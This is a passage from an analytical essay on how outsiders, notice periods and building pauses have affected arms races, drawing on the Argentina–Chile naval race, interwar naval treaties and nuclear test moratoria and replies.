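In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri did not believe it, and Haig later admitted that he sympathized with the British. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning that NATO might invade. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's sympathy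 for Serbia, but notes that another scholar doubts that Russia still sided with Milošević or that the threat of invasion mattered much.

In an arms race, an outsider would often want to tell a government that its rival is not arming and that it need not respond. The government may doubt this, because an outsider who only wants to prevent a race would be tempted to say it whether or not it was true. The government might find it easier to believe from an ally that would want it to arm if the threat were real.

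This is compatible with the case for a neutral mediator. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model has no information of its own and only applies fixed rules to what the governments report. Hörner and colleagues accept that some bias may help when a mediator has independent information to pass on. Kydd's argument also concerns claims that the listener can't check. An inspector's motives matter less if the inspector can produce measurements or photographs for each government's experts to examine.

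Third parties often have their own interests. After the 1973 war in the Middle East, Henry Kissinger mediated between Egypt and Israel partly to win Egypt as an ally and weaken Soviet influence. Such a mediator may still be useful if the rivals know what those interests are. A supplier that profits from selling to both sides is a worse choice for deciding when either has waited long enough. According to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite, single states make up less than a third of the mediators in international crises, so rivals have other options.

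An outsider can also make a government wait too long. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect an agreement, and keeps observing the agreement long after its opponents have stopped. An inspecting body whose budget and reputation depend on the agreement's survival could also be tempted to overlook violations. A rule that it must send every finding to both governments by a fixed date would make violations harder to hide. The rule wouldn't make either government act, and a government that receives a finding and does nothing uses up the time it has to spare without checking anything.

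### When help makes war more likely

The four researchers who studied mediation and arming also examined more forceful kinds of help in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019). They model a government bargaining with a challenger that may have armed in secret. The government makes a single offer, and the challenger accepts it or fights.

Suppose the prize is again 100 and arming costs 7. A war against an armed challenger leaves 60, of which the challenger expects 40 per cent, or 24. A war against an unarmed challenger leaves 80, of which the challenger expects 10 per cent, or 8. The government can offer 24, which any challenger will accept, or risk offering 8, in which case an armed challenger will go to war. The chance of war is the cost of arming divided by the sum of what a war with an armed challenger destroys (40) and how much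 more an armed challenger expects from war than an unarmed one (24 − 8 = 16). That gives 7/56, or 12.5 per cent.

| Intervention | Chance that the challenger arms | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 12.5% |
| An embargo doubles the cost of arming to 14 | 29% | 25% |
| An embargo raises the cost of arming above 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Aid reduces the destruction in any war by 10 | 39% | 14.3% |
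| Military aid raises an armed challenger's share from 40% to 45% | 32% | 11.9% |
| Inspectors publicly reveal whether it has armed, a quarter of the time | 29% | 5.4% |

An embargo makes war more likely unless it is severe enough to make arming pointless, in which case it prevents war. Raising the cost of arms makes the government more willing to gamble on the low offer. The challenger still arms as often as before, because the rate of arming depends on the balance between the government's two offers, which the challenger's costs do not affect. More armed challengers therefore end up fighting.

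The result depends on only one side arming. In the earlier model, where both states can arm, raising the cost from 6 to 6.5 reduces the chance that each arms from 40 to 35 per cent and, without talks, the chance of war from 16 to about 12 per cent. That model is closer to an arms race, so an embargo that raises costs for both rivals is probably less risky than the table indicates. An embargo that falls on the weaker side in a lopsided dispute may be dangerous.

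In the table, inspection lowers the risk of war but not the rate of arming. If inspections succeeded more than about 44 per cent of the time, the challenger would do best to arm every time, because it would get the larger offer once its strength was visible. Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about inspection because the two sides in their model deal with each other repeatedly, so the state that might arm has something to lose. Inspection is therefore more likely to slow an arms race if it is part of an agreement that rewards restraint.

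Military aid that helps only an armed challenger makes war less likely, because the government gambles less often, but it also encourages arming. It may therefore suit an outsider trying to prevent a war, but not one trying to prevent a buildup. A guarantee of help lets a threatened state wait before arming, but a state that expects rescue may also bargain harder or provoke its rival. The guarantor can reduce that risk by promising help only against a rival that arms first, and by withdrawing the promise if the protected state starts the race.

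## Did notice periods and building pauses slow naval races?

Notice periods and building pauses suit warships better than most weapons, because warships take years to build in shipyards that are hard to hide. Argentina and Chile agreed in 1902 to give each other 18 months' notice of any naval increase, and their race stopped, though the notice clause was probably not the main reason. The great powers failed to agree on a pause in battleship building before the First World War. The largest navies kept to such a pause from 1922 to 1936, and three powers then tried a notice period of four months.

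### The race between Argentina and Chile

Chile and Argentina both claimed Patagonia, and by the 1880s both had the export earnings to buy modern fleets in Europe. In 1887 Chile voted £3.1 million for a programme centred on a battleship and two cruisers, and Argentina ordered two smaller battleships a year later. Later responses took much less time, especially once both navies began buying armoured cruisers, which were lighter and usually faster than battleships.

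| Order | What the rival did next | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1887: a battleship and two cruisers | Argentina ordered two smaller battleships | About a year |
| Chile, May 1895: the armoured cruiser *Esmeralda* | Argentina bought the armoured cruiser *Garibaldi* | Two months |
| Chile, April 1896: the armoured cruiser *O'Higgins* | Argentina signed for the *San Martín* on 25 April | Weeks at most, and Argentina may have moved first |
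| Argentina, by May 1898: two more armoured cruisers | Chile looked abroad for ships and loans, and both sides accepted arbitration | No matching order |
| Chile, late 1901: the cruiser *Chacabuco* | Argentina ordered two armoured cruisers on 23 December | Weeks |
| Argentina, December 1901: those two cruisers | Chile ordered two battleships in February 1902 | About two months |

Historians disagree about which country ordered first in the last exchange. Lacoste, in *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)*, writes that Argentina ordered its cruisers before the Chilean Congress secretly authorised £3 million for new ships in January 1902, and that Chile signed the battleship contracts a month later. Bóveda, in *Las maniobras navales de 1902*, writes that Chile ordered the battleships first and Argentina responded with the cruisers. The table follows Lacoste because he gives more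 precise dates for the Chilean steps.

According to Garay (2012), in *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)*, Julio Roca, the president of Argentina from 1898, warned the Chilean envoy in Buenos Aires that Argentina would answer each Chilean purchase by buying twice as many warships. Garay tells this story under 1898, while Lacoste quotes a similar remark from 1900. A government that makes a standing promise like this has almost no decision lag, because it has committed itself to a reflexive buildup before it knows what its rival will buy.

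Roca may have hoped that the threat would deter Chile from ordering anything, but it did not, and Argentina didn't keep to the ratio either. The two cruisers of December 1901, which Bóveda treats as the promise fulfilled, amounted to two ships for one only if they were a reply to the *Chacabuco*. If they were a reply to Chile's two battleships, Argentina was matching ship for ship, with about 15,400 tons against 23,600.

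### Buying half-built ships

Replies could come within weeks partly because European yards had unfinished warships for sale. Some yards started building cruisers before they had a buyer, and some navies would sell ships they had ordered for themselves. In 1895 former Argentine president Roca persuaded the Italian government to sell the *Garibaldi*, whose construction was already well advanced. The ship reached Argentina at the end of 1896, about 17 months after the purchase. Chile's 1887 battleship had taken about three years just to be launched.

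Short fielding times didn't allow Argentina and Chile to wait, although a government that can field a ship quickly should be able to reply late and still be ready in time. Only one navy could buy each ship, so a government that stopped to think might find that its rival had bought the one it needed. According to Lacoste, Italian yards had ten cruisers of the *Garibaldi* type in hand and agreed to sell Argentina six. Chile tried to buy American battleships of the *Indiana* class, but the United States would not sell. Each quick purchase also gave the other side less warning.

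Crews became the next bottleneck. Bóveda reports that more than 300 of the 573 men who brought the *Garibaldi* to Argentina were foreigners. The Argentine and Chilean navies both recruited in Europe, and Argentina failed to hire former Austrian torpedo specialists because the men wanted the higher wages Chile was paying. In May 1902 the Argentine navy minister told Congress that the most serious problem in a war would be finding enough men for all the ships. A navy could buy a cruiser faster than it could train a crew to fight in it, so ships took longer to field than their delivery dates suggested.

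By then, on Lacoste's figures, Chile had 42,840 tons of battleships and cruisers in service and Argentina had 38,990. Chile had more warship tonnage per inhabitant than any other country, 33 kilograms against Britain's 26. New cruisers would have given Argentina the advantage in a war in 1903, but new battleships would have given it to Chile in 1904. Each government could work this out from the order books. Huntington's warning about a rival that expects to lose its lead therefore applied to Argentina, which had a reason to fight in 1903 rather than wait.

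### The 1902 pact

British investors owned railways and other businesses in the region and stood to lose heavily from a war between Argentina and Chile. In March 1902, according to Garay, two London banks joined the effort to prevent one. Barings had influence in Buenos Aires and Rothschilds in Santiago, and they pressed the British government to stop the warship purchases. British diplomats in both capitals then helped arrange the Pacts of May, which the two countries signed in Santiago on 28 May 1902.

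The pacts included a general arbitration treaty and a naval convention. *La paz chileno-arjentina*, a collection of documents printed in Santiago soon afterwards, contains the full text. The convention credits the "initiative and good offices" of the British government and has these main terms:

- Both governments give up the warships they have under construction and make no new purchases for the time being.
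- Within a year of exchanging ratifications, they reduce their fleets to a *discreta equivalencia*, or reasonable balance.
- For five years, neither increases its naval armaments without giving the other 18 months' notice.
- Coastal and harbour defences are exempt, including submarines and other craft used only for that purpose.
- Neither sells surplus ships to a country that has a dispute with the other.

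The governments also extended the delivery dates of the unfinished ships by two months to give themselves time to find buyers. In an exchange of notes, they agreed that the arbitrator, the British government, would settle any disagreement about the balance between the fleets. Switzerland would take over as arbitrator if either country broke off friendly relations with Britain.

A further *Agreement concluded and signed between the Argentine Republic and Chile*, dated 9 January 1903, put the convention into effect. Argentina partly disarmed the *Garibaldi* and the *Pueyrredón*, and Chile did the same to its battleship *Capitán Prat*. All three kept their main guns, because Argentina had no crane strong enough to lift its cruisers' turrets.

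Selling the unfinished ships took longer. In November 1903 a Valparaíso newspaper, quoted by Garay, reported that the Argentine navy minister would not release the cruisers until Chile sold its battleships. By the end of the year Britain had bought the battleships, partly to keep them from Russia, and Japan had bought the cruisers. The resale rule kept the ships out of disputes between Argentina and Chile, but Japan was using the cruisers against Russia within months.

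Britain was far from a neutral mediator. It had money at stake on both sides, was already judging the border dispute, and was building Chile's battleships in its yards. In a manifesto reprinted in *La paz chileno-arjentina*, five Chilean deputies complained that Chile would have to argue its case to Edward VII in London before it could improve a ship's guns or armour, and called the arrangement a badly disguised protectorate. They also pointed out that an arbitrator's role ends once he has given his decision, so if Argentina ignored it, Chile would have the weaker fleet and could rely only on Argentine good faith. The Chilean chamber approved the naval convention by 53 votes to 13.

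### What 18 months' notice was worth

Lacoste records that British yards had promised to finish Chile's battleships in 18 months, the same length as the notice period. Suppose each country needs 18 months to field a new battleship and learns of its rival's order on the day the rival places it. The table shows the time to spare, in months, for two kinds of purchase. It has two columns for the notice clause because the text is unclear about whether a navy "increases" its armaments when it orders a ship or when it receives one.

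| Rival's purchase | No notice | 18 months' notice before the order | 18 months' notice before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new battleship, ready in 18 months | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| A half-built ship, ready in 6 months | −12 | 6 | 0 |

If notice had to come before the order, each side gained 18 months to ask questions, complain or go to the arbitrator. If notice only had to come before delivery, the clause added nothing for a new ship, since the building time already gave that much warning. The clause still removed the danger from half-built ships, which had greatly sped up the race.

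In practice the protection was weaker, because shipyards ran late. Chile's two battleships entered British service in June 1904, about 28 months after the contracts, although the change of owner may have caused some of the delay. Even if a rival had given 18 months' notice before buying a half-built ship, a country that needed 28 months to build one in reply would have finished four months after the rival.

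### Notice, credit or the border?

The race stopped in 1902, when the two countries gave up ships, settled their border, ran out of credit and agreed to give notice. The notice clause did not cause the immediate halt, because the convention's opening article had already cancelled the ships on order and suspended new purchases.

Lack of money had also been pushing towards an end to the race for some time. Garay reports that in 1898 Chile's finance minister found European lenders unwilling to finance more arms. He borrowed £400,000 from the Bank of Tarapacá instead and presented the loan as a domestic transaction to protect Chile's credit abroad. Almost four years later Chile was still ordering ships, and it drew on its gold reserve to pay for the battleships. The lenders' refusal therefore didn't stop Chile while it thought Argentina was still buying. In 1902 the bankers and the British government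 pressed both countries together, so neither had to stop alone. Roca and the American minister in Buenos Aires thought weak credit had ended the race.

The border settlement removed much of the reason for Argentina and Chile to race. In November 1902 the British arbitrator divided the disputed territory, and both countries accepted the result. Argentina also agreed to stay out of Chile's disputes with Peru and Bolivia. When Argentina could afford a large fleet again a few years later, it armed against Brazil, although Chile eventually responded with its own buildup. If a lack of credit had been the only restraint, the race between Argentina and Chile would probably have resumed first.

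This leaves little that only the notice clause can explain. Neither government seems to have given notice under it, and we cannot tell whether it discouraged purchases or neither government wanted any. The clause may have made the other terms easier to accept, because a country that had given up its new ships knew it would not face a surprise purchase the next month.

Lacoste gives more credit to the ideas behind the pacts. Tsar Nicholas II proposed arbitration and arms limits to the European powers in 1898, and Lacoste argues that Argentina and Chile succeeded by adopting these measures, which Europe had rejected. He calls the naval convention the first arms limitation agreement in world history, but Britain and the United States had limited their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817. He also sees the pacts as the start of a century of peace, though the two countries came close to war in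 1978. Garay is less admiring and stresses that the convention confirmed Argentina's naval superiority. If so, Argentina had no reason to challenge the convention until a third navy began to grow.

### Brazil's dreadnoughts

Brazil had not signed the pact. Its navy had decayed during the 1890s while its neighbours were arming, and in December 1904 its Congress approved a large building programme. Garay traces the programme to the realisation that both neighbours had stronger fleets, and adds that the pressure grew in 1905, when sailors from a German gunboat humiliated Brazil by landing there to seize deserters. The Argentine–Chilean race therefore helped to start another race after it had ended.

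Argentina and Chile had more than two years' warning that Brazil would build battleships, but they prepared for smaller ships than Brazil ended up building. Brazil first planned three fairly small battleships, and by March 1906, as Garay shows, a Santiago newspaper was reporting an Argentine plan for 14,000-ton ships in reply. Later that year Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, whose uniform battery of heavy guns made existing battleships obsolete. Brazil then scrapped the ships it had begun, approved a dreadnought design in February 1907 and started building the first ship in April.

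By early 1907 the pact had only months left to run, so its 18-month notice clause amounted to a complete ban on buying for the rest of the term. Argentina and Chile dropped the remaining months instead of giving notice. Garay dates the Argentine decision to 1908, but a five-year term that began in 1902 should have ended by then, so 1907 fits better.

Argentina gained nothing by dropping the pact. Its Congress didn't authorise the money until December 1908, and its officers then twice rejected all the bids before choosing a builder. Argentina ordered its dreadnoughts in 1910, the year both Brazilian dreadnoughts entered service, and received the first in December 1914. An earthquake and a fall in nitrate prices delayed Chile, which ordered its dreadnoughts in 1911.

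Argentina was therefore exposed for almost five years. Brazil did not attack, but the prospect of falling behind alarmed some Argentine ministers. In June 1908 the foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, proposed asking Brazil to hand over one of its unfinished dreadnoughts. If Brazil refused, he would give it eight days and then have the army invade Rio de Janeiro. The plan leaked and Zeballos had to resign.

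Outsiders had much less influence over Brazil than they had had over its neighbours in 1902. Rising coffee and rubber exports paid for the ships, British yards were glad to build them, and the Brazilian foreign minister rejected American pressure to cancel the order. Argentina and Brazil eventually showed some restraint on their own. Argentina's contract included an option on a third dreadnought, in case Brazil went ahead with its third. Unlike Roca's promise to buy two ships for every one, the option let Argentina prepare a response without committing to it. Argentina decided against the third ship at the end of 1910, and by Garay's account the two governments reached a gentlemen's agreement the following March that neither would acquire one.

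### Churchill's naval holiday

Winston Churchill became the minister responsible for the British navy in 1911, two years after the scare over German shipbuilding. In March 1912 he told the House of Commons that Germany would probably begin three large warships in 1913 and that Britain would begin five in reply. He said that if Germany took a "holiday" that year and built none, Britain would build none either. He raised the idea again in March 1913. That October he offered to delay four British ships for twelve months if Germany delayed two.

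A building holiday would have postponed the ships each side feared, giving both governments another year to negotiate. It also looked easy to check, because building a battleship began with laying the keel, the ship's backbone, in a yard where hundreds of people worked. But the holiday was riskier for Germany. British yards could build a battleship in a little over two years, while German yards usually took closer to three, so Britain could probably catch up if Germany cheated, but Germany could not count on catching up if Britain did.

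The German government never took up the offer. The Kaiser replied privately in 1912 that such arrangements were possible only between allies. German officials also objected that idle yards would have to dismiss skilled workers and that the navy would have to build the missing ships later. A German statute fixed the size of the fleet and the schedule for replacing old ships, which made skipping a year awkward. That statute already gave Britain years of notice, but it hadn't prevented the scare of 1908–09, because the British suspected that Germany was building ahead of the published dates.

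No outsider had much influence. Two businessmen, the German shipowner Albert Ballin and the British financier Ernest Cassel, carried messages between London and Berlin, but neither could offer or withhold anything that mattered. In December 1913 the American House of Representatives voted heavily in favour of a naval holiday, with no effect on Germany. The naval race was already easing without any agreement on ships, because Germany had begun to spend more on its army as Russia and France grew stronger.

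### The pause that held

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a new battleship race that none of them could comfortably afford. On 12 November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing a ten-year pause in battleship building and naming the ships each country should scrap. The three powers signed a treaty with France and Italy on 6 February 1922. It capped battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan and roughly 1.7 each for France and Italy.

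The parties could not lay new battleship keels until November 1931, except that Britain could build two ships immediately and France and Italy could begin some replacements in 1927. The parties also had to tell one another when they authorised a replacement and when they laid its keel. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the pause to the end of 1936 for the three largest navies, and all three kept to it. Britain laid no battleship keel between December 1922 and 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties expired. The United States and Japan laid none between 1921 and the last months of 1937.

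The pause gave these navies far more time to spare than a year's holiday would have. Since none of them was building a battleship for most of the period, a country that broke the treaty would have had to start from nothing, and its rivals would have had years to respond. But pauses lengthen fielding times. Firms that made armour plate and heavy gun mountings closed plants and lost skilled workers. Britain built HMS *Orion* in just over two years before the war, but HMS *King George V*, begun in 1937, took nearly four. The newer ship was larger and more complicated, but the lost capacity contributed to the delay. If one country had quietly preserved its factories, it could have gained a lead when the pause ended.

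No third party arranged or policed the pause. The United States hosted the talks, but it was also the richest competitor and Britain's largest creditor, which gave it leverage that an ordinary mediator would lack. As in 1902, a political settlement accompanied the naval one. Britain gave up its alliance with Japan, which had worried Washington, and the powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Argentina's surplus cruisers had been sold and used in another country's war, but the Washington treaty barred its parties from selling or giving warships to any foreign navy. Governments therefore had to scrap or convert most of the battleships they gave up.

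Competition moved to cruisers almost at once. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but didn't limit the number of cruisers. All five navies began building cruisers up to the size and gun limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them, and in 1929 the American Congress authorised 15 more cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits.

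Germany was outside the Washington treaty, although the peace settlement of 1919 restricted its navy. In February 1929 it laid down the *Deutschland*, which carried 11-inch guns and could outfight any treaty cruiser and outrun most battleships. France replied with the larger *Dunkerque*, laid down 46 months later, in December 1932. Italy began two 35,000-ton battleships 22 months after that, in October 1934, and France began one of its own 12 months later. France and Italy were building within their treaty rights, but the race had restarted in Europe while the three largest navies were still observing the pause.

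Japan ended the pause by withdrawing from the treaty. Many of its naval officers had resented the ratio from the beginning, and by the 1930s they had more influence at home than their opponents. Japan gave the required two years' notice on 29 December 1934, so other governments knew when the limits would expire, and Britain was ready to begin *King George V* on the first permitted day. But other governments did not know what Japan would build, and its naval staff had asked for designs of a giant battleship about two months before the government gave notice.

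### Four months' notice

The last general naval treaty between the wars relied more on advance notice than any earlier one. The United States, Britain and France signed it in London on 25 March 1936. It limited the size of ships and the calibre of their guns, but dropped the limits on how many battleships a country could have. Each party had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year. It also had to send the details of each ship, including its displacement, dimensions, speed and guns, and then wait four months before laying the keel. If it changed the design, the four months started again once every other party had received the new details.

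A rule about changed designs would have helped Argentina in 1907, when Brazil switched to dreadnoughts. If two countries build battleships equally fast, and each learns at once when the other lays a keel, a government can wait out the notice period before starting its own ship and still finish alongside its rival. The 1936 treaty therefore gave a government only about four months to decide on a reply, at a time when a battleship took about four years to build. The pact of 1902 had given as many as 18 months. The details disclosed probably helped more than the delay, since a government that knew a ship's size and guns had less reason to assume the worst.

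The three signatories had little reason to fear one another. Japan walked out of the conference in January 1936, and Italy did not join until 1938. Britain made separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union in 1937 that included similar exchanges of information. Governments sent their notices directly to one another, and no outside body collected or checked them.

In February 1938 the three signatories asked Japan whether it was building battleships above the treaty limit of 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say. They took the refusal as a warning, used the treaty's escape clause and raised their own limit to 45,000 tons that June, but they still had to guess what Japan was building. Japan had begun the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

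Germany sent Britain details of its ships, but some were false. It said the battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, when the true figure was about 42,000. Britain had no right to inspect the ships. It suspended the 1936 treaty when war began in September 1939.

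## Have outsiders delayed replies to nuclear tests?

Instruments around the world detect large nuclear explosions, so the dates of a test and of the reply to it are usually public. These dates provide little evidence that outsiders have slowed replies. The United States answered the Soviet return to testing in 1961 within two weeks, and Pakistan answered India in 1998 within 17 days, despite a determined American effort to stop it. The longest delay plausibly attributable to an outsider was of an initial test rather than a reply, when India put off testing in 1995.

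The gap between two tests is longer than the decision lag, because it includes the time the second state needed to prepare. The table gives both in days from the first state's test or announcement.

| What the first state did | Rival's decision | Rival's test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union tested, 1 September 1961 | Day 4 | Day 14 underground, day 236 in the atmosphere |
| United States tested, 3 February 1987 | Made in advance, in December 1986 | Day 23 |
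| India tested, 11 May 1998 | About day 7 | Day 17 |
| United States announced tests, 29 October 2025 | Russia ordered a study on day 7 | None known by mid-November 2026 |

### The moratorium of 1958–61

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts could police a test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened treaty talks on 31 October and stopped testing without a treaty or inspectors, apart from two Soviet explosions in early November. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption first, and Nikita Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. France, which was outside the talks, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961.

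On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, without effect. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August and tested on 1 September. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered on 3 September to ban tests in the atmosphere, but two days later, after a third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests. The first took place in Nevada on 15 September. The reaction time, from Khrushchev's decision to Kennedy's, was therefore about eight weeks, but Washington did not know about the Soviet decision for the first seven.

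Outsiders could only make appeals. Leaders of 25 non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade on the day of the first Soviet test. They later sent two leaders to Moscow and two to Washington to plead for restraint. On 27 October the UN General Assembly asked the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it three days later.

The American reply of 15 September was small and mostly symbolic. The large atmospheric tests over the Pacific that mattered to weapons designers did not begin until 25 April 1962. Kennedy used part of that time to find out what the Soviet Union had learned from its tests. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe analysed debris from the explosions, and only in March did Kennedy announce that he would go ahead. He could accept the delay because American nuclear forces were far larger than the Soviet ones. He also had little choice,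 since the United States had let its Pacific test organisation run down during the moratorium.

### Staying ready to test

That experience shaped the next agreement, a treaty the three powers signed in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and any party could leave on three months' notice. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the government maintain four safeguards, including the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The government kept laboratories, aircraft and a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific for that purpose.

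A state that can test within three months loses nothing by waiting for its rival to give three months' notice. A rival that prepares in secret, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, gives less warning, but readiness still shortens the period in which the rival tests alone. It is hard to judge whether readiness made waiting safer, because neither superpower broke the atmospheric ban. Both also kept testing underground, well over a thousand times in total, so neither was really waiting. The clearest benefit of readiness was political, since it helped win over senators who feared another surprise.

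The United States has applied the same policy to underground tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), it has observed a voluntary moratorium since 1992 while keeping the ability to resume testing at its Nevada site. *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025), from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the test ban, estimates that a test that keeps its radioactivity underground would take at least 36 months. In Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*, a Pentagon official says that a test with few measuring instruments would take only months. A test meant mainly as a political reply can therefore come much sooner than one meant to improve a weapon.

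Rivals also see readiness to test as preparation for a test. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, reports that the United States, Russia and China all keep programmes for resuming tests. Satellite images from 2023 showed expansion at all three countries' test sites, including new roads and tunnels, but such images cannot show whether a tunnel is meant for an early test or a late reply.

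### Two offers of monitoring in the 1980s

On 6 August 1985 the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join it. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said nobody could verify a halt. Two groups of outsiders tried to remove that objection.

The first was the Six-Nation Initiative, in which the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania had been urging the superpowers to disarm since 1984. In October 1985 they proposed a 12-month halt to nuclear tests and offered to help monitor it. At a meeting in Mexico in August 1986 they specified that their scientists would work at listening stations on the American and Soviet test sites, and would inspect large chemical explosions to make sure they weren't being used to disguise nuclear ones.

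The six had some influence on the Soviet Union, which had already stopped testing. In March 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told them that it would extend its halt beyond the 31 March deadline, until the next American test. That test came on 22 March, so the promise did not lengthen the halt, though he later extended it for other reasons, including the Chernobyl disaster. The offer did not change Washington's position. The administration also said that it needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, an objection that better monitoring could not resolve. In December the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987, and it did so on 26 February.

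The second offer came from a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and three around the American site in Nevada. American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan by July. The Soviet government had never let foreigners monitor a test site from so close, and the arrangement did not require an agreement between the two governments.

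The stations could confirm the Soviet halt but not prolong it. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each explosion. The stations made a more lasting contribution to a dispute over Soviet compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was stuck in the US Senate over claims that the Soviet Union had broken it. Those claims depended on converting the strength of a seismic signal into an explosive yield. The old, cold rock under Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so an analyst using Nevada's conversion would overestimate Soviet yields. Recordings from close to the Soviet site helped measure the difference. In 1988 the two governments measured one explosion at each other's test site, and the Senate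 approved the treaty in 1990.

An outsider had helped to correct a misreading, whereas the United States had no such help with the Tallinn missile. But the correction took years, and neither government changed its testing schedule because of it.

### May 1998

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and then stopped. In December 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at Pokhran, its desert test site. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and the prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, did not go ahead with a test. Historians still dispute his reasons, but India did not test for another 29 months. Indian engineers also learned from the warning what the satellites could see, and in 1998 they did much of their work at night and hid the signs of it by day.

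In early April 1998, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, warned President Clinton and other leaders by letter that India's newly elected government was planning to test nuclear weapons. They did not act on the warning.

**11 May.** India exploded three devices. Officials in Washington learned of it from the Indian announcement.

On 13 May, India announced two more, much smaller explosions, and Clinton imposed the economic sanctions that American law required. He had also begun telephoning Sharif to ask him not to test in reply, and he called several more times that month.

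On 15 May, an American team led by Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott met Pakistan's leaders in Islamabad. The team, which included General Anthony Zinni, the commander of American forces in the region, offered to seek repeal of the law that had cut off most American aid since 1990, and to release 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered in the 1980s but never received. The same day, Pakistani scientists told a cabinet committee that they could test within about ten days, because the tunnels had been ready for years.

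On 17 May, the leaders of the main industrial powers and Russia ended a summit in Birmingham. They had condemned India but could not agree on joint sanctions.

On **18 May**, India's home minister, L. K. Advani, said that Pakistan should recognise that India's tests had changed the situation in Kashmir, which both countries claim. According to Pakistani accounts, which differ slightly on dates, Sharif ordered Pakistan's tests around this time.

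**From 19 to 27 May**, teams prepared the site in the Ras Koh hills while the calls from Washington continued. Pakistan sought protection from China but did not get a nuclear guarantee. Opposition leaders and religious parties accused Sharif of weakness, and Benazir Bhutto, his main rival, threw her bangles to a crowd to taunt him. Clinton made his last call on the night of 27 May.

**28 May.** Pakistan announced five explosions, and it announced a sixth on 30 May.

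Pakistan hesitated for less than the full 17 days. If scientists needed ten days to prepare, Sharif took only about a week to decide, and he could hardly have tested much before the last week of May even without American pressure. The American effort probably delayed the reply by a few days at most.

Washington offered Pakistan money and weapons and threatened sanctions. More information would not have helped, because Pakistan already knew what India had done. It wanted a guarantee of protection from India, which the United States was unwilling to give. Sharif later said that Clinton had offered five billion dollars, but Pakistan had reason to doubt American offers. Congress would have to repeal the aid law, and Pakistan had already paid for F-16s that it had not received.

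In military terms, Pakistan could have waited. It almost certainly had usable weapons already, and five Indian test explosions did not change the balance of forces within weeks. Politically, waiting became harder every day. The excuse to test would not last either, because a test in May looked like a reply to India but one the following year would have looked like a separate provocation.

Pakistan might have delayed its test by some months, but only in return for a different offer. The United States could have delivered a few aircraft and some credit for each month without a test, while accepting that Pakistan would keep its tunnels ready. Sharif could then have told his critics that he had postponed the reply without giving it up, much as Argentina kept an option on a third dreadnought in case Brazil built one. Congress would still have had to approve the offer quickly, as Washington had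 about a week. The better opportunity was probably in April, when an American warning might have stopped India from testing, as it had in 1995.

### How to tell a test from an earthquake

By 1998 most countries, but not India or Pakistan, had signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty created an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, to run a worldwide monitoring network and share its data with every member. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that the network has over 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

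Analysts identify underground tests mainly with data from seismic stations. They first compare when the waves reached different stations to find the event's location and depth. Nobody can dig a test chamber ten kilometres down, so anything clearly deeper than that is an earthquake.

They then look at the shape of the signal. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so most of its energy goes into compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground and arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, producing stronger shear waves, which travel more slowly and move the ground sideways. An earthquake also tends to produce much larger surface waves than an explosion with equally strong compressional waves.

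Seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Other stations therefore sample the air for radioactive gases, mainly xenon, and analysts use weather records to trace them back to a source. The gas may leak slowly or not at all. A station in Japan detected xenon 55 days after North Korea's February 2013 test.

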